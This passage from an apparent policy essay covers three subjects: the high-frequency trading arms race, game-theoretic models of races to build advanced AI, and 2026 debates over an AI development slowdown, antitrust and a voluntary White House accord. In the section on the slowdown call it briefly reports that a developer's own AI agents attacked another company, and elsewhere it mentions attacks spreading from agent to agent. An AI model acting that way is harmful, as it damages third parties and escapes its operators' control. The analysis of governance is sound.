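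Each firm earns more by buying speed, whatever its rival does, so both buy it and earn $3 million each instead of $5 million, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. An agreement not to upgrade would save the firms money, but investors would still lose the same $10 million. Faster connections don't eliminate the profits, either. Budish and colleagues found that between 2005 and 2011 the typical opportunity between the E-Mini and SPY went from lasting 97 thousandths of a second to lasting 7, but the profit on each stayed about the same.

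Their remedy is frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them all at a single price. A firm with a lead of a ten-thousandth of a second would benefit only if news arrived in the last ten-thousandth of a second before an auction, which would happen one time in a thousand. If several firms spotted an underpriced offer, they would have to outbid one another for it, and the seller would get a fair price. Speed would be worth much less, so firms would have little reason to pay for it.

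Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured the cost of the race. They used messages from a stock exchange that included failed attempts to trade or cancel, because ordinary market data record only the winners. A typical company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London, had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they accounted for about 20 per cent of all trading. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of wins and losses.

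"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" estimates that the race between high-speed traders works like a tax of about 0.5 basis points on trading, or 50 pence on a trade of £10,000. Ending the race would cut the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by an estimated 17 per cent. Across the world's stock markets, the winners make about $5 billion a year. That figure is extrapolated and could be well off, but the data leave little doubt that the race exists and that investors pay for it.

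An exchange has little reason to switch to batch auctions on its own. Exchanges make money from speed by renting out space beside their computers and charging for fast data, and an exchange that switched would put that income at risk. Traders might also stay where most other traders already are. If the switch succeeded, competitors could copy the design without having paid to prove that it works. A regulator could require all exchanges to switch together, and Budish and colleagues put their proposal to the CFTC. But regulators have mostly left the choice to exchanges. The SEC has allowed a few to experiment, for example by approving an exchange in 2016 that delays all incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second. Taiwan did the reverse in 2020, replacing its periodic auctions with continuous trading.

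### What carries over to AI agents

These rules depend on how financial markets are built. US shares trade on a limited number of venues, which traders reach through licensed brokers. Each venue records its orders and can stop trading. Exchanges therefore enforce a price band by refusing trades outside it, so regulators don't have to detect violations and fine traders. The state has to supervise a few dozen venues and the brokers who connect to them, rather than every trading program.

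The owner of the database with ten users similarly sees every query and can refuse any of them. A version of Rule 15c3-5 would require whoever gives an agent access, such as a payment firm or a cloud provider, to set limits and answer for failures. No single party controls access for agents that meet on the open internet. The circuit breakers that some people have proposed for AI agents would need somebody who can stop all the agents, and a halt that covers only some venues may move the activity elsewhere. Records would also be less complete than in share trading, where Berman's team needed about three months to assemble the data for one afternoon, even with licensed exchanges.

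Mistakes are also easier to reverse on an exchange, which can cancel a bad trade the same evening, whereas nobody can take back private data that an AI agent has sent to a stranger. This is a reason to rely more on limits that apply before an agent acts and less on halts afterwards.

Even with a gatekeeper, a circuit breaker suits only some failures. It could interrupt a spiral of agents reacting to one another, such as an attack that spreads from agent to agent. If the ten database users all had to stop for 15 minutes, each would still gain 5.5 from heavy use when they came back. The two petrol stations would never trigger a breaker, because their prices are steady, though too high.

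Batch processing may carry over to more settings. If restaurants gave tables to whichever agent asked first, users would pay for ever faster agents, just as traders pay for faster connections. A restaurant could instead collect requests until noon and draw lots, so that being first would give an agent no advantage. The restaurant would have less to lose from this change than an exchange does, because it earns nothing from selling speed. But customers who want an immediate answer might go elsewhere.

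## Whether governments are able and willing to regulate

A government may have the power to correct a failure among AI agents and never use it, much as financial regulators have mostly let exchanges decide whether to use batch auctions. The best recent evidence is from September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies called for slower development and the US government had to decide whether to help them achieve it.

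### Why developers race

A developer that delays a model for more safety tests loses customers and perhaps its lead, but everyone benefits if the tests prevent a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the resulting race.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

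Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team with safety *s* lowers it by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*µ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to it. But with *n* teams, it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *d*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that value exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. Adding teams reduces safety because a team's own precautions matter only if it wins, and each team becomes less likely to win.

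The table applies the model's formulas to teams with an enmity of 1. It sets *µ* at 2, so the widest possible gap in capability is worth twice as much as dropping all precautions.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

This race is more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. More competitors usually make it more dangerous too. But if each team knows only its own capability, *µ* is 6 and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

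The result on knowledge is a problem for regulators because many proposals would make developers disclose more. But the model leaves out agreements, and developers can't rely on an agreement to slow down unless someone can check that the others are keeping it. Regulators could avoid much of the problem by having developers disclose to an auditor who doesn't share the information with competitors.

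*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that competitors race no matter how large the disaster would be. If a disaster harms everyone regardless of who causes it, a developer can't escape it by holding back while its rival goes ahead.

### When regulating a race helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a different model to show that forcing developers to be careful can also do harm. In the model, two developers each either take safety precautions or skip them. Skipping them makes a developer faster but risks a setback that wipes out its gains.

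Suppose the prize is worth 100, the developers split it if they finish together, and skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. The model averages payoffs over time, so a prize won at the faster speed counts as 150. If the prize is large and close enough to outweigh the cost of precautions and any earnings along the way, each developer can expect the following payoffs.

| Risk of a setback | Both take precautions | Both skip them | One skips them alone | What developers end up doing |
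|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | Skip precautions |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 75 | Skip precautions |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | Mostly take precautions |

A developer that takes precautions while its rival skips them gets nothing. At a risk of 50 per cent, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and a rule that made both take precautions would raise each payoff from 37.5 to 50. At 20 per cent, the same rule would lower each payoff by 10. At 90 per cent, developers are usually careful without a rule because of the danger to themselves. With the speed advantage assumed here, regulation helps when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent. The upper limit rises with more competitors, because a single reckless developer can win the race.

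Catching violators may not be enough to deter them. In the model, a developer that the regulator catches loses its earnings for that stage but can still win the prize. When the prize is large and close, losing those earnings barely affects behaviour, so an effective penalty would have to put the prize at risk, for instance by banning the developer from releasing its AI system. Detection works much better when the prize is far off, but Han and colleagues find that too much monitoring can then suppress risks worth taking.

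Their measure of welfare counts only the competitors. If a setback also harms the public, regulation can be worthwhile at a risk far below 33 per cent. A government would still need some idea of the risk and the speed advantage, and nobody has measured either for the most advanced AI.

### The call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, summarises his two reasons for wanting to slow AI development. AI was speeding up the development of its successors faster than safety research could follow, and the attack on Hugging Face in July had exposed weak safeguards. He wanted companies to begin by giving independent evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have. He also wanted rivals to coordinate on a slower pace, which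 he thought would require the government to grant a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google all backed him. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had recently gone further and resigned, partly because, he said, the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

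President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after the essay appeared. In a post that Monday, he argued that the government already had enormous power over the companies and that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong leader. He added that opposition to AI pleased only China, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση της AI*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, criticised the idea of Congress acting on AI.

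Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected to the waiver. Speaking for himself, he said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar complaint. The large companies also disagreed about what they needed. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said it was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for a waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, however, describes companies asking Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption", which is much broader than Amodei's wording.

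A developer will sometimes accept the disadvantage of holding back alone, without any agreement, at least when its own agents have just attacked another company. Holland & Knight reports that OpenAI paused some of its training and its work on its next model after the Hugging Face attack. But a pause puts a developer further behind the longer its rivals carry on.

### Why rivals can't simply agree

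When competitors agree to slow down, their customers get less, just as they do when two petrol stations agree to keep prices high. A slowdown might also protect the public, but US cartel law doesn't clearly take that into account. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a "pacing agreement" as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation.

A good motive may not be a defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled on a professional society's ban on engineers competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that it couldn't justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of unnamed antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, quotes one who thinks this ruling may prevent agencies from weighing safety against lost competition.

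Narrower cooperation is much safer legally. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement in which US authorities said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. But the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them.

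The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and was reportedly considering new guidance. But an assurance from the department wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, and on 18 September AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the complaint alleges an unlawful agreement to slow development and cites the public endorsements of Amodei's proposal.

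Congress could protect an agreement between developers with a statutory exemption, but almost none of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts wanted one, and most preferred guidance from the agencies. The state could also set safety requirements itself. Developers would then be obeying a law rather than making a deal with their rivals, so they wouldn't need a waiver to comply. One of the experts favours this kind of regulation because the major developers have shown that they lack the right incentives.

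### A voluntary accord

The administration chose a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed it on 29 September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of checks in the accord: internal controls on models, a team that tests those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that reviews the audits. None of them limits how fast a company develops AI, so the accord doesn't provide the slowdown Amodei asked for.

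The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". In Crawford and Ostrom's terms, it is a norm without an "or else". It may still have some indirect force, because the FTC can act against deceptive claims. A company that publicly promised audits and then skipped them would risk an FTC case. The FTC has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices.

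In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). It began work on a 120-day timetable and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The Justice Department added a task force in November, but its job is to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, not to enforce the accord.

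The companies accepted some deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December they are to form internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to have completed a first board review. These dates make it easier to see who has kept the accord, but there is no penalty for missing them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the signing that the White House was considering making the accord legally binding. The politics may also change. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate the companies.

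### Countries face the same problem

A government that regulates alone faces much the same problem as a developer that slows down alone. If strict rules drive AI companies abroad, the country loses jobs and tax revenue while the companies carry on elsewhere. In 2023 the legal scholar Simon Chesterman called the result the "tragedy of AI governance", in which the countries with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and vice versa.

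Some people conclude that a country should avoid restricting its own developers and try to slow down everyone else's. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this strategy has severe problems even for a country that cares only about itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. That is plausible if each country expects a disaster to affect it no matter who wins the race, but each would still need to know that the others had stopped.

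The fear of driving companies abroad applies to some rules much more than to others. A developer can escape a law on training by moving its training to another country, but a petrol chain has to obey the local pricing law wherever its agent runs, because its customers are local. A cap enforced by the database's owner also binds foreign agents, because they need access, while a fine may never reach a user who lives abroad. Governments can therefore do more alone by regulating local sales and access than by pursuing the owners of agents.

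Governments still need one another when, for instance, agents attack computers in several countries at once. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would create a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on the technology. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November. The channel could help the two countries contain an attack, but it doesn't commit either of them to restrain its AI developers.

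Stan notes that Europe ratified a treaty in May 2026, presumably the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which opened for signature in 2024. That convention covers AI systems in general and has no specific rules for how agents interact.

### Whether governments would regulate badly

Ferguson fears that large AI companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. Airlines once benefited from regulation in this way, when the US Civil Aeronautics Board in effect ran a cartel for them. From 1938 the board decided which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. A Senate subcommittee reported in 1975 that the board had granted none of the 79 applications it received from would-be airlines between 1950 and 1974. Flights within California, which the board didn't control, cost roughly half as much as comparable flights between states.

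The best reply to concerns about regulatory capture is that voters can correct a captured regulator through their legislators, as when Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978. The public has no such power over a private standards body that the same companies control. But the airline correction took 40 years. An AI regulator would be harder to capture if it exempted small developers from its most expensive requirements and published the reasons for its decisions.

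Officials may also know too little. Since 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors had reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The auditors who noticed what the department missed were public employees too, so a government could fix the problem. Some forms of enforcement also need less expertise, such as counting database queries or auditing prices without reading the pricing program.

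Making a law can take so long that the technology changes in the meantime. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the EU has since postponed its duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, more than six years after the proposal. Governments can move faster under laws they already have, as the FTC did when it opened its investigation. They can also approve rules that an industry drafts, as US regulators did soon after the flash crash. The White House accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay, but it was easier to agree on because it created no legal duties.

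### Whether states will still need their citizens

Voters can correct a bad regulator only if the government has reason to listen to them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove much of that reason by making governments less dependent on people for taxes, labour and military service. In the past, a state that needed skilled workers had reason to build schools, and one that needed a willing army had reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may give people even more influence than elections do.

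If AI systems do most of the work, governments will get more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can give less attention to their citizens. If machines do most of the policing and fighting, a government no longer has to worry that its forces will refuse an order. People may also find the law harder to understand or challenge if AI drafts and interprets it.

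Gradual disempowerment can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. A company that replaces people with AI gains an advantage over one that doesn't, and a country that automates its army gains one over its rivals. Each may be acting sensibly while people as a whole lose influence, which makes this a collective action failure. Governments might try to stop it, but the companies that profit from automation would have more and more money to spend on influencing them. People might remain prosperous but have little say or, in the worst case, be unable to meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment.

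One objection is that votes count even when the voters produce little. Most pensioners no longer work and none serve in the army, yet politicians court them. This shows that voting by itself gives people some influence, although pensioners also live among workers and soldiers whom the government needs.

The comparison with oil states is also disputed. Norway was a strong democracy before it found oil and remains one, even though it now earns a great deal from it. In a 2011 study that followed countries over many decades, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that greater reliance on oil and minerals didn't generally make countries less democratic. Good institutions may therefore survive when a government comes to depend less on its citizens, even if that dependence helped to create them. But AI might replace officials, police and soldiers, which oil never did in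 Norway.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress by leaving AI companies with fewer paying customers, and frightened voters could demand a halt while governments still need their support.

Governments still need their citizens' labour. According to Kulveit and colleagues, about 60 per cent of US national income pays for labour, a share that has barely changed in a century. If they are right, laws that give citizens a share of AI profits, or that keep people in charge of the police and courts, will be easier to pass now than after labour's share has fallen.
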